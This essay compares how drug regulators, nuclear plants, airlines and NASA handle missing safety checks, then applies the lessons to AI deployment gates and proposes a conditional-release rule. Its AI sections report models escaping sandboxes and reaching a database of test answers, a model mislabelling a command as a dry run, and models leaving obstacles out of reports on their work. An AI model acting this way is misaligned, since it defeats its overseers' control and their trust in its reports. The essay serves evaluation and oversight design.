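More runs can settle a noisy result, but they don't help when a check is missing because the equipment is broken, the answer would come too late or somebody forgot. Drug makers, nuclear plants, airlines and launch teams have dealt with missing checks for decades. Their rules generally don't allow work to proceed without a required check, but they make exceptions. These exceptions differ in what must replace the missing result and how long it may stay missing.

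### Drugs that decay before the test is finished

Positron emission tomography (PET) is a medical scan that shows where a slightly radioactive drug, usually injected, collects in the patient's body. The most common PET drug contains fluorine-18, which loses half its radioactivity every 110 minutes, so about one part in 9,000 is left after 24 hours.

A sterility test takes days because the laboratory has to wait to see whether microbes grow in a culture. If the producer of a short-lived radioactive drug for medical scans waited for the result, the entire batch would decay before release, and the patients who needed it would miss their scans.

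The US rule for PET drugs is *What controls and acceptance criteria must I have for my finished PET*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). By default, a producer may not release a batch until it has checked the batch against its specifications, someone has reviewed the data, and a designated, qualified person has signed.

Every batch can be released before its sterility test is finished. The producer has to start the test within 30 hours of finishing production, although a weekend or holiday can extend this limit. If the sample waits longer than 30 hours, the producer must show that the delay does not affect the result. If the batch fails the test, the producer must immediately tell every facility that received it, and must report its findings to them once it has investigated.

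Some producers objected to the immediate warning. According to the FDA's summary, they argued that growth in a culture can come from a laboratory error, that an investigation can take two to four weeks, and that the patient will already have had the injection (Federal Register, 2009). The FDA kept the warning in its rule because it wanted doctors to know about a possible risk to their patients. A doctor who knows about the result can still watch for signs of infection.

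The FDA has a different rule for endotoxins, which are toxic fragments of bacteria. The producer may ship the drug while the endotoxin test is running, but nobody may give it to a patient until the result is acceptable. Because the test runs during delivery, it protects the patient without adding much delay.

### When the testing machine breaks

The other exception, called conditional final release, covers a malfunction of the laboratory's equipment. If the malfunction prevents one of the required tests, the producer may still release the batch on these conditions:

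- It has data from the preceding consecutive batches, made by the same methods, showing that this one will likely meet the specifications.
- The batch meets all the other acceptance criteria.
- It keeps a reserve sample.
- It promptly corrects the malfunction, runs the omitted test on the reserve sample and documents its efforts to prevent a repeat.
- It immediately tells the receiving facility if the late result is outside the specifications.
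- It documents everything it did, including why it released the batch.

The rule sets no deadline for the repair, but the producer may not release another batch of the drug until it has corrected the malfunction and completed the omitted test. The FDA expected this to cause little hardship because it believed that malfunctions were rare, that producers typically stopped anyway until they had fixed the problem, and that many hospitals could buy the drug elsewhere in the meantime.

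Two measurements are never exempt. The first, radiochemical identity and purity, shows whether the radioactivity is attached to the right molecule. If it isn't, the drug may collect in the wrong part of the body and produce a misleading scan. The second is specific activity, the amount of radioactivity in a given quantity of the substance. The FDA added it after a commenter pointed out that, for some drugs, the quantity of substance affects where the drug goes or has its own effect on the body.

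The exception relies on the batch being like the ones before it. Earlier good batches are stronger evidence when there are more of them, but the rule sets no minimum. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be almost 14% after 20 good batches in a row, and at most about 1.5% after 200. These figures assume that nothing has changed between batches, which is why the batches have to be consecutive and made in the same way.

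Some producers also wanted the exception to cover an "inconclusive result" or an "invalid condition". The FDA refused because such vague terms might allow a release when there was too much uncertainty about the drug. It did widen the exception from a complete breakdown to any malfunction, since a machine can run and still give wrong readings.

The FDA gives the example of a liquid chromatograph, a machine that separates a sample into its ingredients and draws a peak for each. If the chart's baseline drifts but the peak has its usual shape and production went normally, it is reasonable to blame the machine rather than the drug. A producer needs a reason like this to think the equipment is at fault, because an unexplained odd result may be due to contamination, just as an evaluation may crash because the AI model is defective.

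Producers also wanted to finish the omitted test only "if possible", because the radioactivity might be gone by the time the machine works again. The FDA refused this too and recommended that they develop substitute tests. For example, if the instrument that measures the dose breaks, a laboratory can dilute a sample by a known amount, measure it on another device and calculate the original strength.

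### What the hospital is told

The FDA's draft rule would have required the producer to tell the hospital immediately that a test was missing. Several commenters argued that hospital staff would not know how to interpret the notice and would worry needlessly. The FDA agreed that the notice would not contain enough information to be worthwhile, and dropped the requirement. The producer now tells the hospital about the omitted test only if the batch later fails it.

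This is the weakest part of the rule. The FDA required a warning about a failed batch so that staff could act on it, usually by not giving the drug to patients. But the FDA concedes in its Federal Register analysis that recalls are usually impossible because the drugs decay so quickly. If the repair takes a day, the patients will already have had their injections. A doctor who had known about the missing test could have ordered from another producer or postponed a non-urgent scan.

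There is little evidence about how well the rule works. When the FDA issued it, the agency had no reports of harm from PET drugs, but it did not treat this as proof of safety. Most of the drugs were on the market without its approval, and it is difficult to trace an infection to an injection because hospital patients can catch infections in many ways. The FDA said it could not estimate how much the rule would reduce the risk.

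### Nuclear plants: a missed test is not a broken pump

A nuclear plant has pumps, valves and diesel generators that stand idle most of the time but must work in an emergency. An idle pump can fail without anyone noticing, so the plant's licence requires staff to test it at set intervals, for example every month. The licence also sets out what the plant must do, and how soon, if safety equipment is not working. In serious cases, the plant must shut down the reactor.

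Plants used to treat equipment as broken if staff had missed a required test of it. The deadlines for broken equipment applied once staff discovered the omission, and some were too short to prepare and carry out the test. A plant could therefore have to shut down even if the untested equipment, such as a pump, probably worked.

In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changing the rule that nuclear plants must treat equipment as broken if a required test was missed. In *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications*, a letter to the operators of all light water reactors, the type used in US power plants, the NRC called this assumption "overly conservative" because the vast majority of tests show that the equipment works. A missed test leaves the equipment's condition unconfirmed but is not evidence of a fault. The NRC considered 24 hours an acceptable time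 to complete the test before a plant had to take the steps for broken equipment. Plants could choose whether to adopt the change.

As with a crashed evaluation, the argument depends on why the result is missing. Forgetting to test a pump normally has nothing to do with the pump's condition, but a test that stopped halfway because the pump made a strange noise could indicate a fault.

Blocking is also less safe for a reactor than for a batch of drugs. Davis (2000), in *Forwarding of TSTFs*, a submission from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, pointed out that shutting down from full power adds risk. Some tests also add risk because staff must take equipment out of service or change how the plant is running. A strict rule could therefore make the plant temporarily less safe.

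### From 24 hours to a month

The NRC had chosen 24 hours by engineering judgement, because it lacked the tools to work out a suitable period for each case. Some tests took longer to arrange, and others could not be done with the reactor running. Davis counted more than ten occasions since 1996 when the NRC had agreed not to enforce the rule after a missed test.

Davis also reported that the industry searched 11,393 event reports from 1995 to 1998 and found 170 that concerned missed tests. In 12 of them, the equipment failed when plants later did the test. All 12 failures were in tests that nobody had ever done on that equipment. The search found no failures in tests that staff normally did but had missed.

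This supports the NRC's argument for routine tests, but the evidence is limited. Even if all the other 158 cases were routine, finding no failures among them would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 2%. The results are more worrying for tests that had never been done, which failed at least 7% of the time, and probably more often, since some of the 170 cases must have been routine.

In 2002, the NRC extended the grace period for missed tests at Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant in Maryland (Skay, 2002, *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2*). The limit had been 24 hours or the normal interval between tests, whichever was shorter, and it became whichever is longer. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the plant must evaluate and manage the risk. The industry's draft had required only an evaluation, and NRC staff added the requirement to manage the risk (Federal Register,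 2001).

*Q96*, a practice question linked to a 2018 licensing exam, shows how the dates work. The test checks each month, which counts as 31 days, that the pipes of the emergency cooling system are full of water. Each date in the table is at 1 pm, except that the scheduling margin ends in the morning:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 11 | Staff do the test |
| November 11 | The next test is due |
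| November 19 | The 25% margin that plants get for scheduling runs out |
| November 21 | Staff discover that they missed the test |
| November 22 | The grace period would end under the old 24-hour limit |
| December 22 | The grace period ends under the new limit |

The grace period starts when staff discover the mistake, not when the test was due. The plant cannot extend it by another 25%, to December 29. If staff have not done the test by December 22, the equipment counts as broken and the usual deadlines begin. If the equipment fails the test before then, the deadlines begin at once.

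By December 22, the pipes could have gone 72 days without a test that is supposed to happen every 31. The NRC's formula shows what such a gap does to the risk. If equipment fails at a constant rate λ while idle, and staff test it at intervals of T, the average chance that it is out of action is

q = ½ × λ × T

Suppose an idle pump fails once in 10,000 days on average. With a test every 31 days, the chance that it is out of action averages 0.16% and reaches 0.31% just before each test. If 72 days pass between tests, the average is 0.36% and the peak is 0.72%. The risk has more than doubled, but from a low level and for only one interval. If the same stress, such as corrosion, could also disable the backup pump, the plant's operators have to account for that separately.

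The extra month starts when the missed test is discovered, so a plant that overlooks a test for six months gets as much time as one that notices the next day. The period has to start then to be useful, since a plant cannot do a test it doesn't know it has missed, but the evidence that the equipment works becomes weaker the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

Several conditions limit the risk of delaying a missed test. Staff have to do the test at the first reasonable opportunity, even if the full month has not passed. They have to record every missed test in the plant's system for correcting problems, where NRC inspectors can see whether the number is growing. For important equipment, they should calculate the risk rather than only describe it. According to Skay's amendment, delays matter much for only a few kinds of equipment, such as emergency diesel generators and high-pressure injection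 pumps, which staff can generally test quickly. Such equipment therefore seldom needs a long delay.

The NRC said the risk could still become significant if missed tests became much more common, if a plant had a dangerous combination of missed tests or equipment under repair, or if a plant managed its risks badly in general.

### Later limits on the grace period

The extension left open whether a plant could use the grace period for a test it had never done. All 12 failures in the industry's search involved such tests. The NRC's *Case Study 8* (2009), from a meeting with the industry, argues that a plant could use the grace period if there was a "reasonable expectation" that the equipment worked and would pass the test. Its example is an electrical contact in a relay that nobody had tested, although staff had tested the contacts next to it.

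The case study also quotes NRC guidance that equipment is either operable or inoperable, with nothing in between. A plant therefore cannot spend the month undecided about whether the equipment works. It needs good grounds for believing that it does, and the grace period ends the day it loses those grounds.

In October 2012, NRC staff provisionally accepted a proposal to clarify when plants could use the rule, especially after a long time without a test. NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox STS*, the model licence conditions for one make of reactor, contains the stricter wording in its Revision 5.0:

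- The plant must expect the equipment to pass, and its evidence must be stronger the longer ago the last test was.
- If the last test was long ago or never happened, the plant needs a rigorous evaluation, based on objective evidence, that gives high confidence.
- Good results from similar equipment are not enough by themselves.
- The plant must write down its reasons in enough detail for a knowledgeable person to follow them.
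- The plant may not use the grace period repeatedly to stretch the interval between tests.

The ban on relying on similar equipment is stricter than the FDA's rule, which accepts earlier batches as evidence for a new one. The difference is reasonable. A PET batch has no history of its own, and the batches before it came from the same process only hours or days earlier. A pump usually has its own test record, and two pumps of the same model may have had very different wear and maintenance.

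The model conditions also cover tests that staff can do only after the plant has started. Normally, all required tests must be up to date before the plant enters a state in which it relies on the equipment. But one emergency pump runs on steam, and testing it after maintenance requires a steam pressure of more than 800 pounds per square inch, which the plant doesn't have while it is shut down. If the pump has passed every other test possible by then and nobody has reason to think it is faulty, the plant may start up without this test, but only as far as it needs to in order to do it. Staff do the test once the steam reaches the required pressure.

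### Airliners: a list of what may be broken

In aviation, pilots and mechanics more often face a known fault than a check they cannot do. An aircraft is certified on the assumption that everything installed in it works, so by default a single broken instrument grounds it. Exceptions are set out in a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without each one.

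*Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that not every flight needs every piece of equipment. An aircraft that will not meet icing conditions can fly safely without its de-icing equipment, and one that will not fly at night may not need a landing light. Each airline writes its own minimum equipment list (MEL), usually starting from a master list for the type of aircraft, and submits it to the FAA.

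Any item that affects airworthiness must work unless it is on the list. The list doesn't need to mention wings, engines or landing gear, because leaving them off already forbids a flight without them. If someone forgets to list an item, a fault in it grounds the aircraft, perhaps unnecessarily, but the list does not let the aircraft take off with a fault that nobody has considered.

An item also counts as inoperative if it does not always function normally, so a gauge that works on three attempts out of four is inoperative. The airline may have to switch off or secure an inoperative item, put a notice beside it for the crew and follow special procedures. If the list treats a second item as inoperative because of the fault, the crew cannot use that item until mechanics repair the original fault.

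Each item on the list belongs to a category that sets the deadline for repair:

| Category | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

The day the crew or a mechanic records the fault does not count toward the limit. If a pilot reports a category B fault on Monday morning, the three days are Tuesday to Thursday, and the aircraft must be repaired before it flies on Friday. Category A items have their own limits, which can be a number of flights instead of days. According to the definitions quoted in *MEL Question*, a thread on a forum for airline pilots, each limit is given in the remarks beside the item.

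With the FAA's authorisation, airlines may extend category B and C repair deadlines themselves, but they have to notify the agency. They may not do this for category A or D.

Some equipment can never be on the list. The regulation in eCFR excludes three groups:

- equipment that the aircraft's certification rules require and that is essential for safe flight in all conditions
- equipment that an airworthiness directive, an official order about a safety problem, requires to be working, unless the directive makes an exception
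- equipment that the operating rules require for a particular kind of flight

If one of these items breaks, the airline can still ask for a special flight permit, for example to fly the aircraft to a repair base. The permit covers a particular flight or purpose and does not allow the aircraft to return to normal passenger service.

The list relies on engineers having worked out in advance what the loss of an item does and what can replace it. This approach works well for a broken landing light, because the crew knows what is missing and can plan a daytime flight. It is harder to apply to a missing test result, because nobody knows whether there is a fault to plan around. The airline must also watch for combinations of faults, because two that are harmless separately may affect the same task.

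The time limit on repairs matters even when the aircraft is safe without the item, because the longer it flies with one fault, the more likely something else is to break before the repair. The FAA wants repairs made as soon as practicable and does not intend the minimum equipment list to allow flying with broken equipment indefinitely.

### The Shuttle's fuel sensors

Launch teams can nearly always wait, because keeping a rocket on the ground harms no one. But waiting can be expensive, and nobody can repair the rocket after launch.

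The Space Shuttle's external tank had four engine cut-off sensors near the bottom of its hydrogen section. The engines normally stopped with some hydrogen left, so the sensors were needed only if a leak or another fault emptied the tank early. The engines then had to stop before their pumps ran dry, because running without fuel could have torn them apart. Two sensors had to read "dry" to trigger the shutdown. Before launch, controllers sent a signal that imitated an empty tank and checked that each sensor responded.

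On July 13, 2005, one of Discovery's sensors kept reading "wet" during this test. Discovery was due to make the first Shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia in 2003. NASA's launch rule required all four sensors to be working, so managers called off the launch, although two working sensors would have been enough to stop the engines.

Engineers could not be certain of the cause. They swapped the wiring of two sensors so that, if the fault returned, its location would help show the source. NASA also prepared an exception that would allow Discovery to fly with three working sensors if the fault returned in a form the engineers had predicted and understood. On July 26, all four sensors worked, and Discovery took off without needing the exception.

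NASA had therefore decided before the next countdown how it would handle a second failure. It would launch with three working sensors out of four only if the fourth had failed in a familiar way. The FDA's demand for a reason to blame the testing machine is similar, because in both cases an unexplained fault might affect more than the part where it appeared.

In September 2006, one of a set of four sensors on the Space Shuttle Atlantis failed. Managers waited a day, all four sensors worked at the next attempt, and the Shuttle launched. The delay allowed a launch under the rule but did not explain the fault. A connection that fails one day and works the next may fail again during the flight, so an airline would treat it as broken.

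On December 6, 2007, two of Atlantis's sensors failed during the same countdown. The rule by then required three, so managers again called off the launch. Spare sensors provide good protection if they fail independently. If each had a 2% chance of failing, two or more would fail in only about one in 430 countdowns. A double failure therefore strongly suggested a common cause, which could disable the remaining sensors too.

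For the next attempt, on December 9, NASA tightened the rule to require all four sensors and shortened the launch window, which left more fuel in reserve. One sensor failed, so NASA called off the launch. On December 18, engineers attached extra instruments, filled the tank, and traced the fault to a connector that carried the sensors' wiring through the tank wall. They replaced it with a version that had soldered pins, and Atlantis launched on February 7, 2008.

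The case supports a strict default. The signals from all four sensors passed through the same connector, so the sensors gave less protection than they appeared to. NASA found the problem because it kept stopping for a backup system that it would probably never have needed. This caused a two-month delay.

### Challenger and the reversed burden of proof

NASA had been less strict on the night before Challenger's last flight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets, and cold made the rubber slower to spring back and close a gap. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because the forecast was much colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature at any earlier launch.

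No Shuttle had ever flown in such conditions, so the evidence NASA needed did not exist. NASA managers challenged the engineers' reasoning, arguing that the data did not prove cold was to blame because hot gas had also leaked past O-rings on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight on January 28, and all seven people on board died.

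The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, published its report in June 1986. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that night they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who changed his recommendation, described the same reversal.

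The reversal made the missing evidence count in favour of launching Challenger, whereas under the normal rule the same weak data would have stopped the launch.

The existing data were stronger than anyone on the call realised. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This was a good reason to wait for a warmer day, though it would not have been proof.

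The commission also found that exceptions had become routine. After serious O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center made the joint a formal reason not to launch, then waived that restriction for six flights in a row. No procedure ensured that more senior managers knew about it. The FDA does not allow even a second PET batch until the producer has completed the omitted test. A similar rule at NASA would have grounded the Shuttle after the first waiver until engineers had dealt with the joint.

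## What can be released before a slow evaluation finishes, and who may allow it?

NASA kept waiving the restriction on its booster joint because no rule required the waivers to end. An AI developer faces a similar temptation to grant a waiver when a model is ready but an important evaluation still has weeks to run. Because the delay arises without any error or equipment failure, a waiver can look like a formality.

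### Why some evaluations take weeks

Computers can run thousands of short test questions at once, but this does little to speed up an evaluation that depends on people or includes tasks that each take days.

In Anthropic's biology trial for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model it released in November 2026, experts had 16 hours each to work on a difficult problem with the model's help. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 worked on one about rare earths. If they all used their full time, the two scenarios took 512 hours of expert work before anyone graded the reports.

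Even a finished trial may not settle whether to release a model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below its higher biological danger level. thezvi agrees, but objects that Anthropic should state what higher score would have changed its conclusion. A deployment gate needs that threshold to be set before the trial starts.

Outside assessments can take longer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the safety organisation Apollo Research. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

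Testing a model on a long agent task takes at least as long as the task itself, even when no people are involved. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*, a Russian news report, describes two demonstrations of Fable 5.2. In one, more than a thousand agents built an operating system in eight days. In the other, agents took about 30 hours to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem.

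The sequential test described earlier needs at least 20 runs to pass a model. With eight-day tasks, doing them one after another would take at least 160 days. A team can run all 20 at once and finish in eight days, but it pays for every run, even if the first five would have been enough to fail the model.

### Running a short suite first

Anthropic used a short suite for its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. The company blocked its internal coding agents from using the first usable version and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light checks in parallel. One check replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents. In another, security experts tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused, and the team found no evidence of coherent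 misaligned goals. Research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed it. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need many transcripts to find them. The automated auditor had trouble simulating very long work sessions. The small group of testers also gave the model less varied work than the whole company later did, and the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it with future models.

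A short suite is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose a full suite has 1,000 tasks and the short suite is a random 100 of them. If a fault affects one task in 20, the short suite has a 99% chance of triggering it. If the fault affects one task in 1,000, the chance is about 10%, compared with 63% for the full suite.

The short and full suites have to run on the same version of the model, with the same tools, instructions and filters. The short suite should also include some of the long tasks, which a hurried team is likely to drop first. The team should record how often models that passed the short suite later failed the full one. Until it has that record, passing the short suite justifies giving the model to only a few people.

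### Reusing an earlier model's results

Results can differ greatly between models with similar names. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Reusing the 5.1 result for 5.2 would have overstated the rate almost sevenfold.

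That mistake would have been overly cautious, but a new model can also be worse than the one before it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and adjusted what the models refuse. A team that relied on the older model's results would have missed both changes.

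Dangerous capabilities can also grow from one model to the next. In Anthropic's biology trial, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

A team can safely reuse an evaluation result if nothing that could affect it has changed, including the model's weights, tools, instructions and filters, and how the grader works. For example, the team can reuse a result after adding a new payment page, but not after training the model on a new set of examples.

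Some differences between the tested model and the released one are acceptable if they can only make the released model less dangerous. For example, Fable 5.2 is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, so a low danger score for Mythos is good evidence about Fable. The reverse inference is weaker because a low score for Fable may only show that its filters work. The filters also need a new test whenever they change. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but test results for the old filters cannot establish that.

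When the weights have changed, a developer can still assume as a precaution that the new model crosses any danger threshold the previous one crossed, and keep the safeguards. This adds a margin of safety, which reusing a good result from an older model does not. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Fable 5.1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher biological danger level, and it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model's skills there had increased.

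### Testing an earlier snapshot

A developer can also start a slow evaluation before training ends, using a snapshot of the unfinished model, but the snapshot and the final model may behave differently. Staff at Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview internally, nearly all with earlier versions. The company adjusted the training and believes the final model is greatly improved. Later training can also introduce a fault, which would make a clean result from the snapshot falsely reassuring.

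Snapshots are more useful for measuring the limits of a model's skill. METR, which tests frontier models, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. thezvi quotes a description of this snapshot as stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. If the stronger snapshot stays below a danger threshold, the released version probably does too, but a low score from a snapshot weaker than the released version doesn't give that assurance.

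A result from an earlier version of the model carries over to the final one only if later training has not changed the skill or behaviour that the evaluation measures. The final model must also have the same tools and the same amount of computing time for each answer. The team can check whether the result carries over by running a smaller set of tasks on both versions. But this comparison can take hundreds of runs of each version, so testing the earlier version may save less time than the team hoped. If the two versions clearly differ, the slow evaluation has to start again on the final model.

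Developers can also use an early snapshot to rehearse evaluations, even if it doesn't match the final model. After the 24-hour review, Anthropic concluded that it should practise its evaluations on an even earlier version to find problems with the tests. If the harness crashes in rehearsal, the team has time to repair it before testing the release candidate.

### What a small release can find

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. The rarer a fault is, the less likely the small group is to encounter it.

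If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a stage of 100,000 conversations, this gives:

| How often the fault occurs | Expected number of cases | Chance of at least one case | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 300,000 |
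| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 30 million |

Suppose the small group has 20,000 conversations a day. It will finish the stage in five days but would need about four years to have a good chance of running into the rarest fault in the table. If the public then has 50 million conversations a day, that fault will occur about five times on the first day.

Faults this rare matter in practice. Monitoring of internal use at Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. In one case, a version with read-only permission tried to post a comment online and falsely labelled the command a dry run. At a rate of one in 500,000, a sample of 100,000 responses has only an 18% chance of containing a clearly dishonest response.

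The developer also has to notice the faults that occur. If monitoring catches one case in five, the developer will notice on average two of the ten expected cases of the most common fault in the table, with a 14% chance of noticing none.

The formula treats the conversations as a random sample of later use, which they often aren't. A few hundred security specialists will not ask what teenagers ask, and 100,000 conversations about similar work provide less information than 100,000 varied ones. Attackers also behave differently from ordinary users. They search for the one request in ten million that gets past the safeguards, and can repeat it once they find it.

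The more basic limit is that a staged release finds faults by letting them occur in use. This is acceptable when a fault means a wrong answer or a broken file, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because even one case may do unacceptable harm and the evidence may not appear until long afterwards.

Even a release to staff alone can harm outsiders, because restricting who can use a model does not restrict which systems it can reach. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models, including one not yet released, escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into a database that held the answers to their test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

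### Waits set by the calendar

Some developers have begun to schedule waits in advance so that nobody has to argue for each one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal "speed limits" to keep AI models from building their own successors without human control, and describes steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

One step is to wait 14 days after training ends before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, according to a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and that it could grow over time. He suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase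 substantially.

Häggström finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, the waits will add 84 days in total. He wants Anthropic to stop developing such models altogether. Tech Trenches objects, on more practical grounds, that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait and Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies.

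How useful a wait is to a deployment gate depends on what the developer learns during it. The exemption lets Anthropic test the model for two weeks, which is long enough for an eight-day agent task and perhaps for a 16-hour expert trial. An assessment like Apollo's would take longer than that, and longer than a 90-day wait. The passage that Häggström quotes also doesn't require Anthropic to have any particular result by day 14. Such a wait can end while the evaluation is still running, much as Argo Rollouts can promote a new version when its timer expires. A gate should therefore require the evaluation result as well as a minimum wait.

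Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use also has a fixed length, but it ends with a recommendation and a decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on this kind of review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next.

A hold can also last until a particular piece of work is complete, instead of until a set date. Anthropic had planned to release Mythos widely in February 2026 but delayed this by four months to build protection against misuse, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian report. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's view that the delay probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months over competitors.

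### A rule for conditional release

Sometimes releasing a model before a check is complete is reasonable. A developer could allow it under a rule like this, which borrows much of its structure from the industrial rules for missing checks:

1. Before an evaluation starts, the developer lists the checks that it may finish after release. The list contains only quality checks, and only for models that run on the developer's own servers.
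2. Nobody may waive a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of the safeguards against misuse, or any required check on a model whose weights the developer is about to publish.
3. The team must show that the result is missing for a reason unrelated to the candidate, such as a broken grading service or a test that always takes two weeks. An unexplained crash does not qualify.
4. The team must supply other evidence about the same kind of fault, from the same version of the model. Results from an older model or a snapshot may support this evidence but not replace it.
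5. Only a small, monitored group gets the model. The developer tells the group which check is missing and forbids uses where a mistake would be hard to reverse.
6. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the weights, instructions, filters and tools, and runs the missing check on that copy. It does not change the released version in the meantime.
7. The approval sets a deadline, based on how long the check normally takes. Nobody may extend it.
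8. If there is no pass by the deadline, or if the model fails earlier, the release software automatically returns the group to the previous version.
9. A named person outside the product team approves the release in writing, with reasons. That person's pay and targets must not depend on the launch.
10. The developer releases no newer version of the model while the check is outstanding.

The last condition matters most to teams that release often. Suppose a team ships a new version every week and its slowest check takes ten days. Without this condition, each result would arrive after the team had replaced the version it applied to, and users would never have a fully checked model. If a serious fault needs urgent repair while the check is running, the developer can return to the previous version instead of shipping another unchecked one.

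Automatic withdrawal needs software that stops a release when time runs out, rather than promoting it. Fast withdrawal is technically possible: according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch. The timer for a conditional release should likewise be outside the product team's control.

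Deciding who may approve a release is harder. At Anthropic, research leadership lifted the block on Mythos Preview. Those leaders understood the tests, but researchers also stood to gain from using the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That puts some distance between the decision and the product team, but the review is optional, which makes it a weaker check than a required one.

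An independent approver may know less about the model than the people asking for the waiver. The evaluation team should therefore write the case, and the product team can comment on it. The developer should also compare late results with those that arrived on time. If 1% of candidates normally fail a check, but two of the last 20 conditional releases failed it afterwards, the approver has probably been too lenient.

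### A crashed quality test

Suppose a developer wants to release an update to a coding assistant that runs on its own servers. A required quality check has 500 tasks and a threshold of 85%. The outside service that grades the answers breaks down after 320 tasks, of which the model has solved 300. Its score on all 500 tasks could be anywhere from 60% to 96%, so the gate holds the update.

The team tries to grade some of the current model's answers and gets the same error, which shows that the candidate did not cause it. The harness had shuffled the tasks, so the 320 graded ones are a fair sample, and the candidate solved 94% of them. To pass, it needs to solve only 125 of the remaining 180, or 69%. The candidate has also passed its safety tests and a short suite of other coding tasks.

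This case meets the conditions. The head of reliability, who does not work for the product team, approves a release to 2% of users until 5 pm on Friday. These users have about 25,000 conversations a day, which should be enough to reveal common faults. The developer tells them about the missing grades and stores a frozen copy of the model and its 180 ungraded answers.

If the service recovers on Thursday and accepts 158 of those answers, the update passes with a final score of 458 out of 500, or 91.6%, and the developer can widen the release. If the service is still down at 5 pm on Friday, the software withdraws the update, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. That will annoy the team, but the deadline gives it a reason to look for another solution earlier in the week. For example, engineers could grade the 180 answers by hand, so the team wouldn't need a waiver.

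### A missing biological-risk test

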